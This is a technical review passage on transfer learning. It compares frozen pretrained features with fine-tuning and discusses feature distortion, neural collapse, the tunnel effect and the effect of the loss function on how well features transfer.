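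The representation error persists here because pretraining from very small initial weights leaves features that encode only the source task's answer. Real networks are less extreme, and the probing experiments showed that their late layers keep a good deal of information that the labels did not require. Tahir and colleagues also proved that standard measures of the distance between two datasets need not predict whether transfer will work, because transfer depends on the features that the network learned from the source.

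*Deep Transfer Learning with Ridge Regression* (Tang and de Sa, 2020) gives a convolutional example. A linear classifier was fitted to the penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, to read house numbers in street photographs. It reached only 64.4% accuracy with 73,000 training images, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the low score. A different learner that used features from several frozen layers reached 88.8%. Part of that gain may come from the learner being nonlinear, but its selection procedure left out the penultimate layer for this task. On object photographs drawn from ImageNet, where the penultimate-layer features suit the task, the linear classifier reached 95.1% and the other learner only slightly more, at 96.3%.

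Adding features can therefore lower the representation error, but it also gives the head more to learn. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculated where the balance lies. Their "pretraining" is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which unlabelled data vary most, and their head is a linear regression on the top k directions. Without a penalty on large weights, noise contributes to the head error in proportion to

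k/(n − k) if k < n, and n/(k − n) if k > n.

With 2,048 features, this factor is 0.11 for 20,480 labels and 39 for 2,100 labels. It falls to 0.95 for 1,000 labels, but that is too few to determine all the weights, and part of the signal is missing. An unpenalised head therefore performs worst when the number of labels is close to the number of features, and adding labels can make it worse. This is one reason practitioners usually penalise large weights.

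Njaradi and colleagues found that keeping only a few directions works best when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce. Keeping nearly all of them works better when there are many labels, or too little pretraining data to find the right directions. Experiments on Pythia, a family of transformer language models, showed a similar pattern. Models pretrained for longer benefited from stronger compression when a probe had 2,000 labelled sentences, but with only about 100 it was again best to keep many directions. The researchers attribute this to a poor match between the task and the main directions of the pretrained features.

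### Sharing the cost of the representation

The results so far take the features as given. Two papers from 2020 show how source tasks can supply most of the data needed to learn them. Suppose there are T source tasks with n₁ labelled examples each, and a target task with n₂. In every task, the label depends on the input through the same representation, followed by a head specific to that task. The learner fits the representation and the source heads together, freezes the representation, and fits a new head to the target data.

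Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved that the excess error on the target is at most of the order of

(1/ν) √[(C(H) + T·C(F)) / (n₁T)] + √[C(F) / n₂],

leaving out logarithmic factors. C(H) measures how complex the possible representations are, C(F) does the same for the heads, and ν measures how diverse the source tasks are. Learning the target task alone gives about √[(C(H) + C(F)) / n₂], so the target labels have to pay for the representation as well as the head. With transfer, all n₁T source examples share the cost of the representation, and target labels pay only for the head.

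Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtained a bound that falls faster with the amount of data, for squared loss and linear heads. If the representation is itself a linear map from d inputs to k features, the excess error is of the order of

σ² [dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂], compared with σ² d/n₂ without transfer.

For example, a problem might have 1,000 input dimensions, 10 features, 100 source tasks with 10,000 examples each, and 2,000 target examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then 0.01σ² + 0.005σ² = 0.015σ² with transfer and 0.5σ² without. More target labels can reduce only the 0.005σ² term. The 0.01σ² term depends on the source data, and that error remains in every later task that uses the frozen representation.

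Dividing by n₁T was the advance, because earlier bounds by Maurer and colleagues improved with the number of source tasks but not with the number of examples per task. They had assumed only that the tasks were random draws from a common pool. Their bounds fit practice badly, since ImageNet is a single task with over a million examples. Du and colleagues note that their own result also covers one source task with many classes, provided the classes are diverse enough.

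### What the source and target must share

These savings depend on strong assumptions, mainly that some representation in the class considered suits every task, including the target, and that the source tasks together use all of it. The second condition is called diversity. If no source task depends on a certain feature, the source data can't show whether a representation has that feature right, and so can't help a target task that needs it. In the linear case, diversity means that the source tasks' heads, as vectors in the k-dimensional feature space, are spread roughly evenly across all directions. A thousand tasks that all depend on texture would provide many examples but little diversity.

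Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution. Du and colleagues relax this for linear representations, requiring instead that the source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. The part of their bound that comes from the source data grows as this coverage weakens. Going from holiday photographs to X-rays would violate the stricter condition and might violate the weaker one.

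Both papers also assume that training finds the representation with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent on a deep network may not do. For deep networks, C(H) contains a product of limits on the size of each layer's weights, so it can become very large as layers are added. The bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why transfer reduces the number of labels needed than for predicting the size of that reduction for ResNet-50.

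Even a source task that needs the right feature may leave it in a poor form. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied pretraining data that contain a core feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature, which merely goes with it. They then train a new head on data where the spurious feature no longer helps. In their two-layer linear model, the best predictor for the pretraining data gives the core feature a weight of

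α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

and the spurious feature a weight of 1 − α, where η_core and η_spu are the noise levels in the links between each feature and the label. If the network has merged the two into one feature in these proportions, a new head can stretch or shrink the mixture but cannot separate it. When the core noise is half the spurious noise, α is 0.8, and after long training the new head's error is at most 25% above the best possible. When the core feature is much the noisier of the two, the error can be far above the best possible.

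### How fine-tuning distorts good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning averaged seven points below linear probing on ten sets of shifted test images, even though a fine-tuned network can represent anything a linear probe can by leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. They also proved that fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on shifted data even in a very simple network.

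Their model is

f(x) = vᵀBx,

where the matrix B, with k rows and d columns, plays the part of the backbone and the vector v is the head. For training examples (x_i, y_i) with errors e_i = vᵀBx_i − y_i, the squared loss has the gradients

∂L/∂v = 2 Σ e_i Bx_i and ∂L/∂B = 2 Σ e_i v x_iᵀ.

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, so that x_iᵀu = 0 for all i, then the loss gradient with respect to B gives zero when multiplied by u, and Bu keeps its pretrained value throughout training. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions in the span of the training inputs. The head is not restricted in this way, because the same v multiplies both the changed and the unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change in the features "feature distortion".

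A case with two inputs and one feature shows the consequences. The true weights are (1, 1), so the correct answer is the sum of the inputs. The pretrained feature is (1, 1)/√2, which points in the same direction as the true weights and differs only in scale. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with label 1.

A linear probe keeps the feature fixed, so v/√2 must equal 1, which gives v = √2. The resulting weights are (1, 1), and the probe also predicts the correct output for the unseen input (0, 1).

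Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and adjusts v and the feature weights (b₁, b₂) together. Since the training input has nothing in its second position, b₂ stays at 1/√2. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes:

v² − b₁² = 0 − 1/2 = −1/2.

Training ends when the network fits the example, which happens when vb₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives b₁ ≈ 1.13 and v ≈ 0.88. Because b₁ has grown, the head can fit the example with a smaller v than the probe needed. But b₂ has not grown, so the network predicts 0.88 × 0.71 ≈ 0.62 instead of 1 for the unseen input (0, 1).

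| Training method | Head v | Feature weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 0.88 | (1.13, 0.71) | 1 | 0.62 |
| The same, with features learning 100 times more slowly than the head | 1.39 | (0.72, 0.71) | 1 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |

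The outcome depends on how fast the features learn compared with the head, as the third row shows. Stopping early would not help, because v only rises during training and the prediction for (0, 1) never exceeds 0.62. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would not help either, because the calculation already assumes infinitely small steps.

Starting from the probe's head avoids the problem. The network already fits the training example, so e = 0, both gradients are zero and the weights don't change. This is the reason for training the head before fine-tuning. Chollet gives the same advice because large steps from a random head can damage the features, but in this example the features are damaged even when the head starts at zero and the steps are tiny.

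### The general theorem

For any number of inputs and features, Kumar and colleagues proved that at every moment of fine-tuning

√L_out ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

L_out is the average squared error on the shifted test data, and w* is the list of true weights. σ_min(Σ) measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest angle between the space the pretrained features cover and the directions missing from the training data. φ measures how far the initial head is from the ideal one, and ε measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal features.

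The theorem requires more unseen directions than the two-input example has, but adding two inputs whose true weights are zero is enough. If the test inputs vary equally in all directions, the lower bound on √L_out is 0.24, and the actual value at the end of training is 0.38.

The proof generalises the conserved difference in the example. The matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant during gradient flow, so the head cannot change much unless the features change too. In unseen directions the features keep their old values, so the network does well there only if the head moves close to its ideal value. But that movement changes the features along the training directions, which causes errors there. The network therefore gets some test inputs wrong whether or not the head moves close to its ideal value.

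As the pretrained features approach perfection, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On data like the training set, fine-tuning has lower error when the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them until a head fits the training data exactly. No head can do so on the original features. For probing followed by fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues proved zero error on shifted data only when the features are perfect, and in that case the probe alone is enough. With good but imperfect features, the case that matters in practice, support for the combined method comes only from experiments.

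*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives another reason why probing first may protect features. With the usual classification loss, the head's weights grow during probing. Larger weights make the output more sensitive to changes in the features, so fine-tuning can fit the data while moving the features less. The analysis treats the network as nearly linear in its weights, so it applies only when fine-tuning changes the weights little.

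### Where the assumptions fail

Unlike in the linear model, each filter in a real convolutional network responds to many different images, so training on one image changes the features of others. Kumar and colleagues measured this in a ResNet-50 by comparing features before and after fine-tuning on photographs of animals. The features of images like the training set moved by an average of 0.0188, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of images like the training set moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas in the linear model features in unseen directions do not move at all. Uneven change may still cause the accuracy loss, but the linear theorem does not establish that for deep networks.

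The theorem also requires good features and test inputs with directions that the training data lack. When neither condition holds, fine-tuning does better. For example, suppose the true weights are still (1, 1), but the pretrained feature is (1, 0), which ignores the second input. The training examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. The best linear probe has v = 1 and predicts 0 for (0, 1), however many labels it is trained on. Fine-tuning from a zero head ends with v = 1 and the feature (1, 1), which gives the correct prediction for every input. It can learn the missing direction only because the training data contain it.

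A pretrained backbone often has all but a few of the features a task needs. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses this situation in a nonlinear network. The target function is a sum of m + 1 ReLU units, of which pretraining has found m. A linear probe on these m features has a representation error that training the probe cannot remove. Fine-tuning after probing doesn't fully solve the problem, because the probe compensates for the missing feature by giving the known ones the wrong weights. Once the network learns the missing feature, the head must correct these weights, and ordinary fine-tuning alters the old features during this correction.

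Their remedy is to let the head learn much faster than the layer below, as in the third row of the table. In the limit where the head learns infinitely faster and the new unit starts very small, the old features stay fixed while the new one develops. The number of examples needed to learn the new feature grows with the number of inputs d but does not depend on m, whereas learning all the features from scratch takes at least on the order of md examples. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal features, and d at least on the order of m².

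Boursier and Flammarion dropped the right-angle assumption in a simulation with 20 known features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Every method except the linear probe fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the differences on test data came from what happened to the features. Probing followed by fine-tuning did well at first, then distorted the old features about as much as plain fine-tuning. The fast head and a penalty for moving the backbone's weights away from their pretrained values both kept the features nearly intact and generalised much better, though they needed more rounds of training.

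Choices made before pretraining can also affect the outcome. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied linear networks in which each input has its own path to the output. They found a trade-off between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones, but a smaller initial scale in the earlier layer let the network do some of both. This helped most when the new task needed only a subset of the pretrained features. In their model, the balance of scale between the layers changes how they represent the pretrained solution but not the solution itself, so two backbones with equal accuracy on the source task could respond differently to fine-tuning. The same initial settings also affected generalisation in ResNets trained on small photographs and house numbers.

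Another option is to train a second network beside the frozen backbone to supply what its features lack. For this design, *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) proves that, with enough target data, the excess error is at most a constant multiple of the smaller of a linear probe's error and that of a comparable network trained from scratch, plus a term that shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the part of the answer the frozen features miss is a smooth function of the input. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of many labels, so it does not cover the small datasets for which people most often freeze a backbone.

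## Experiments that cut a network and retrain the rest

Theory shows that frozen features limit what a head can do, but its linear models cannot show at which layer of a real network that limit becomes severe. To find out, experimenters have cut trained networks at different depths, kept the lower part, and trained new layers or a linear probe on top. The late layers often transfer worst. Much of the later research is about whether this always follows from training on labels or depends on particular datasets and settings.

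### One network cut at seven places

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two equal halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images. They trained a separate eight-layer network, a close copy of AlexNet, on each half. Then, for each n from 1 to 7, they kept the first n layers of a trained network, gave the layers above them new random weights, and trained the result on half B.

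If the kept layers come from the network for half A, the accuracy on half B shows how well A's features serve a new task. But accuracy could also fall because of the cut itself. Yosinski and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the kept layers came from B's own network, so that the task never changed. They trained both versions twice, once with the kept layers frozen and once with every layer free to change. An uncut network for 500 classes reached 62.5% accuracy, and the others compared with it as follows:

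| Source of the kept layers | Kept layers frozen | Kept layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Half B (same task) | Equal at layers 1 and 2, worse at 3 to 6, especially 4 and 5, nearly equal at 7 | Equal |
| Half A (new task) | Almost equal at layers 1 and 2, slightly worse at 3, clearly worse at 4 to 7 | Better by 1.6 points on average |

The control with frozen layers unexpectedly did worse than the original network. The frozen features still held enough information, since the original upper layers had worked well with them, but retraining failed to find an equally good set of upper layers. Yosinski and colleagues call the cause "fragile co-adaptation". Neighbouring layers adjust to each other while all eight train together, and the upper layers cannot always recover that arrangement when the lower ones are frozen. The problem almost disappears when the network is cut near the top, because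 there is little left to relearn.

Comparing the two rows separates the effect of broken co-adaptation from that of specialisation to A's classes. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss on the new task also appears in the control, so broken co-adaptation is the main cause. At layers 6 and 7, the control has nearly recovered but the features from half A still fall short, so specialisation is the main cause. The loss at layer 7 was about 8 points. A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain it, because the new task had 645,000 labelled images.

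Co-adaptation matters most when someone cuts a network in the middle and trains several new layers on top. A single linear head trained with the usual classification loss doesn't get stuck in this way, because that loss has no poor local minimum in the head's weights. If a linear head does badly on middle-layer features, the more likely reason is that no weighted sum of them separates the classes. The drop in performance from cutting mid-network may also depend on the architecture. AlexNet has neither shortcuts nor batch normalisation, both of which make deep networks easier to train, so a ResNet might relearn its upper layers more successfully.

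### Distant tasks and random filters

A random split of ImageNet's classes produces similar halves. Each gets about six or seven of the 13 kinds of cat, for example. To test less similar halves, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. They sorted most classes using ImageNet's hierarchy and placed the remaining 68 by hand. The accuracy lost by freezing features again grew with depth, but faster, and reached 25 points at the last layer they tested.

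Features from the distant half still beat random ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze untrained filters in the first layers, accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was close to guessing with three or more. This seems to conflict with a 2009 study by Jarrett and colleagues, in which random filters did almost as well as trained ones on Caltech-101, a small collection of photographs. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the trained networks in that study had overfitted, which made the random ones look good by comparison. Their own design also differed from the earlier one in several details, and their network with three random layers never managed to fit even its training images. Random filters therefore failed in this set-up, but some might have worked with better settings. Alain and Bengio's untrained network did help to separate handwritten digits, but that is a far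 easier task.

Fine-tuned networks that started from half A's layers ended up 1.6 points more accurate on half B than a network trained only on B, and 2.1 points more accurate if they kept at least five layers. They were also 1.4 points more accurate than a fine-tuned control that trained for just as long, so longer training was not the reason for the gain. Pretraining can therefore help even when the new task has hundreds of thousands of labels, provided the pretrained weights can change.

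### Neural collapse

In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that may explain part of this specialisation. After a network classifies every training image correctly, its training loss can keep falling, because the probability of the right class can always move closer to one. During this phase, the penultimate features of each class draw together around their average, the class mean. The class means also spread out symmetrically. They become equally distant from their common centre, and the cosine of the angle between any two of K means, measured from that centre, approaches −1/(K − 1). With three classes they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with 1,000 classes they are almost at right angles to each other.

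Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure it for a pair of classes by

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class means).

If each class has a variance of 1, V is 0.25 when the means are 2 apart and 0.01 when they are 10 apart. V is zero when collapse is complete.

It may seem that features this closely fitted to the old classes should be useless for new ones, but Galanti and colleagues argue the opposite. They assume that the source and target classes are random draws from the same pool. In that case, they proved, collapse on the source classes carries over to new classes as the number of source classes grows, as long as the features keep all the class means apart. Tight clusters then make few-shot learning, which means learning from a handful of labelled images per class, easy. With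 k new classes and n images of each, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most

16(k − 1) × V × (1 + 1/n).

For five classes with five images each, the bound is 76.8V, so it improves on guessing only if V is below about 0.01. Stronger assumptions about the shape of the clusters give much better bounds.

Their experiments support the general idea. They trained convolutional networks, with and without shortcuts, on between 5 and 60 source classes, froze the networks, and fitted a linear head to new five-class tasks. With more source classes, the features of the new classes clustered more tightly and the head became more accurate. On three of the four image collections, however, V remained much larger for the new classes than for the source classes, so "collapse" on new classes means moderately tighter clusters.

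In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) use "collapse" only when the features of each class converge to a single point as training continues. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, the spread of features within each class approached zero for the training images but not for the test images. Complete collapse on test images is hardly possible, because if the features of every new image landed on the mean of its correct class, even a network trained on ten photographs would classify as well as any classifier could.

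They also give an example in which collapse would severely limit transfer. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and its features collapse to one point per group, even for new images. A head trained on these features to predict the original class can predict only one class for each group, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

In a realistic test, Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle. They saved copies of the network at several stages of training and fine-tuned each to recognise the eight original classes. Accuracy was lower for copies whose features had collapsed more. This is only indirect evidence about frozen features, because the researchers left out their linear-probe results, which were much worse than the fine-tuning results. The more collapsed copies had also usually trained for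 longer on the two-group task, so other effects of long training could have contributed to their lower accuracy.

### Where the collapse happens

Distinguishing feature collapse on the source data from collapse on the downstream data resolves part of the disagreement. In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the spread of features within classes on each separately. On downstream data, tighter clusters went with more accurate linear probes, both across ImageNet networks of several designs and across the layers of a single ResNet-34. This is because compact classes are easier for a linear probe to separate.

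The relation was less regular on source data. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of augmentation and of adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Networks with more spread within the source classes transferred better to CIFAR-10 up to a point, then worse, and the turning point differed between experiments. There must be a turning point because an untrained network's features are very diverse but hardly separate any classes. Low collapse on the source data is therefore a poor guide on its own for choosing a backbone, and the backbone's features on the new task are more informative.

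### Higher source accuracy, worse features

A change in the source loss can have the same effect. For *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine versions of the loss, eight networks for each. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the penultimate features for eight other image collections. They also measured how well the features separated the ImageNet classes:

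R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

where distance means one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. R² is zero if images of one class are as far apart as images in general, and one if each class has collapsed to a single direction.

The table shows four of the losses. Softmax is the standard loss described earlier. Label smoothing gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability. Cosine softmax scores each class by the angle between its weights and the features. Squared error trains the scores towards fixed target values.

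| Source loss | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Food, frozen features | Car models, frozen features | Car models, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Networks trained with cosine softmax score 0.9 points higher on ImageNet than those trained with standard softmax, but their frozen features score 23.6 points lower on classifying car models. Choosing a backbone by ImageNet accuracy would therefore select the worse one for that task. Fine-tuning removes almost all of the difference. Fine-tuned networks averaged 86.2% across all eight datasets after softmax training and 85.1% after cosine softmax training, and most of that gap came from one dataset of scenes.

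The contrast suggests that the loss mainly changes the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks trained with different losses and found that their features were similar for about the first two-thirds of the blocks. In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of activations were above zero after softmax training, but fewer than 25% were after training with cosine softmax or squared error. Fine-tuning changes these late layers considerably, whereas a frozen backbone passes their output to the head unchanged.

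To check that class separation was responsible, and not some other difference between the losses, the researchers varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and class separation (R²) from 0.236 to 0.634, but accuracy at classifying car models from frozen features fell from 62.9% to 38.6%. At a temperature of 0.08, ImageNet accuracy was still 77.6%, but accuracy on car models had dropped to 25.7%, so past a certain point extra separation damaged the features without improving performance on the source task. Data augmentation, by contrast, improved ImageNet accuracy without much change in class separation.

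Greater separation does help when the new task uses the old classes. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet classifier and trained a new one for the same 1,000 classes on 40,000 images. This time the features from standard softmax did worst. Slightly greater separation also helped on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes. They describe the more separated features as overfitted to the source classes, though not to the source images.

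### The tunnel effect

The damage may extend beyond the penultimate layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on every layer of networks that classify small images. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh of 19 layers already reached 95% of the final accuracy. The remaining layers hardly improved accuracy but greatly compressed the features, which ended up varying noticeably in only about ten independent directions, the same as the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues call the early layers the extractor and the compressing layers the tunnel. In ResNet-34, the tunnel began at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and layer 29 on CIFAR-100.

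They then trained probes on the same frozen layers to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not learned. Accuracy rose through the extractor and fell through the tunnel, so the best features for the new task usually came from the last layer before the tunnel. The tunnel's compression of features resembles neural collapse but starts much sooner. In VGG-19, the features in the deeper layers lost most of their directions of variation within the first 75 steps of training.

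Training on more source classes shortened the tunnel, but adding more images per class did not change its length. Making a simple fully connected network deeper only lengthened the tunnel, which suggests that the task may need a fixed number of layers and that the rest only compress. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) uses this to save computation by detecting the split while the network is still training and removing the layers after it.

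The tunnel layers do learn something. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their initial weights and left the rest of VGG-19 unchanged, the network's accuracy fell sharply, so the layers can be removed without this loss only if a new classifier replaces them.

### Which networks have tunnels

All these networks had learned from 32 × 32 pixel images in at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, asked whether larger images and other training settings would change the result. They trained 64 networks, most of them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers. For each network and each new dataset they computed

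share retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the penultimate layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer).

A network with 60% accuracy at its best layer and 45% at the penultimate one retains 75% of its best accuracy. Harun and colleagues averaged this percentage over eight new datasets and counted an average below 80% as a strong tunnel, which 39 of the networks had. Another 13 had medium tunnels and 8 had weak ones. Only 4 retained at least 95%, which counts as practically no tunnel.

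These proportions depend on which networks the researchers chose to train, so the comparisons between matched networks are more informative:

| Change, with other settings matched | Share retained before | Share retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Removing the first two pooling steps from a VGG network for small images | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Deepening a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |

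In Harun and colleagues' statistical model of all their results, the number of classes had the largest influence on the share retained. To separate the effect of class count from that of the amount of data, they trained networks on 10,000 images divided into 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel. With the number of classes fixed at 100, increasing the images per class from 100 to 700 made much less difference. The experiments of Galanti and colleagues lacked this control, so adding source classes would normally also have added images.

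Raising the resolution from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels increased the share retained only slightly, and raising it to 64 × 64 made no clear difference. Higher resolution greatly increased another measure, the product of a network's accuracy above chance on its source task and its accuracy above chance on the new one. Some of that gain may come from sharper images, which make both tasks easier at every layer.

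Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks pretrained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, some with labels and some by self-supervision. Two modern convolutional networks and four vision transformers had no tunnel, while two ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and one without, had weak tunnels. The researchers therefore proposed a revised hypothesis, in which the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and takes up the whole network when the data is diverse enough.

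Cutting popular ImageNet backbones at the penultimate layer is thus much safer than the CIFAR experiments suggested. But the new datasets in these tests mostly showed animals, flowers, vehicles and other objects like those in ImageNet. For the house numbers that Tang and de Sa used, earlier layers of an ImageNet ResNet-18 seemed far better than its penultimate layer, a difference that an average over object photographs can miss.

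Even an ImageNet network can develop a strong tunnel under unusual training settings. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained ResNets with very small initial class scores, for example by raising the softmax temperature. The softmax then gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, and the network has to enlarge its scores to reduce the loss. It does this by aligning successive layers along a few shared directions, which grow much faster than the others. In a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet, the scores varied in 947 independent directions after normal training, but in only 128 after training with small initial scores. The drop in probe accuracy on new data from the best layer to the last rose from 5% to 22%.

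This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures produce worse features. It may also explain why tunnels are so prominent in VGG-19, whose scores start out small without any change to the temperature.

### How class count may reconcile the findings

The number of source classes limits how much information a fully collapsed layer can hold, because the means of K classes span K − 1 directions. With only two classes, animals and objects, the means span a single line, and the layer loses whatever distinguishes a cat from a horse. With a thousand classes, they span 999 directions. New images need not land exactly on the old class means, so their positions between those means can still be informative. ImageNet has no giraffe class, for example, but photographs of giraffes might all fall in a similar place relative to the means for zebras, camels and other animals. In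 a network trained only to separate animals from objects, they would fall near the same point as every other animal.

As the number of source classes grew in Galanti and colleagues' experiments, the features of the source classes collapsed less, because the task was harder, while the features of new classes clustered more tightly. The networks that transferred best therefore had relatively little collapse on their source data, as in Hui and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies partly agree. Compact clusters for the new classes helped transfer, as Li and colleagues also found.

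*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that collapse conflicts with transfer when a network learns coarse categories and the new task divides them further. In the usual case of a large source dataset and smaller new ones, it describes collapse as compatible with good transfer. This account fits the two-group experiments well but fits Kornblith and colleagues' results less well, because their networks learned 1,000 classes and cosine softmax still lowered accuracy on all eight new datasets. Finer division could explain the drop on car models, since ImageNet has only a few kinds of car, but it can't explain the drop from 92.4% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are broad. Having many classes therefore reduces the harm from collapse, but for a fixed number of classes, stronger collapse on the source data can still make the features worse.

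*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes that, for networks trained without labels, the spread of features within a class matters only along the directions a classifier uses to tell the new classes apart. Features can vary in other directions and still be useful, and a different task may need that variation.

### Building a part to discard

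If collapse is useful for the source task and harmful for transfer, a designer can try to confine it to layers that nobody will reuse. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR already do something like this by training the backbone with extra layers on top, called a projector. Masarczyk and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which removing the projector during training compressed the backbone's features and made them less useful for later tasks.

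In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) apply the idea to networks trained on labels. They place a two-layer projector between the backbone and the classifier, and fix its weights from the start in the symmetrical arrangement that class means approach under neural collapse. This encourages collapse in the projector. In the backbone, an extra loss term works against it:

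L = −(1/N) Σ log(distance from image i's features to the nearest other features in the batch),

where N is the number of images in the batch and the features have been scaled to length one. If two images have almost identical features, the distance between them is close to zero and the term becomes very large, so training pushes them apart.

After training, new tasks use the backbone alone. The whole network, including the projector, classifies the source images and detects unfamiliar ones. Compact classes help with detection because an image that belongs to no known class is easier to spot when the known classes occupy little space. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

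For a 17-layer VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the errors, with the last two columns averaged over eight other datasets, were:

| Features | Error on source classes | Error on new tasks | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.2% | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| New design, backbone output | 15.5% | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| New design, projector output | 12.6% | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The projector's features score 24.5 points lower than the backbone's on new tasks but are much better for detection, so discarding the projector has a large effect on both. The complete network scores only 0.4 points lower than the ordinary network on its source task.

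However, the benefit for new tasks varied widely between designs. Compared with an ordinary network, the error fell by 7.7 points for VGG and 1.7 points for ResNet-18, and barely changed for a small vision transformer. Detection improved in all three designs.

The VGG result also depended on the type of normalisation. Harun and colleagues had replaced batch normalisation in the backbone with a combination of group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, and weight rescaling. When they put batch normalisation back and kept the rest of the design, the backbone's error on new tasks rose from 41.9% to 52.0%, above the ordinary network's 49.5%.

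## Benchmark comparisons of frozen, fine-tuned and fully trained networks

The experiments above mostly changed one thing at a time in networks trained for the purpose. Benchmarks instead train the same backbone in several ways on many datasets, which helps show how often frozen features are good enough for real tasks. Fine-tuning usually performs better when labels are plentiful, but its lead ranges from nothing to more than fifty points. With about a thousand labels or fewer, frozen features often match or beat it.

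### The first results

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a close copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, froze it and fitted linear classifiers to its late layers. On Caltech-101, with 30 labelled images per class, their best classifier reached 86.9% accuracy. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature, had reached 84.3%, and a two-layer convolutional network without ImageNet training had reached 65.5%.

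The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of classifier. A linear SVM scored 77.1% on the last convolutional layer, 84.8% on the fully connected layer after it and 83.2% on the next one. Later layers add no information, so the convolutional layer scored lower only because its information was harder for a linear classifier to use with so few labels.

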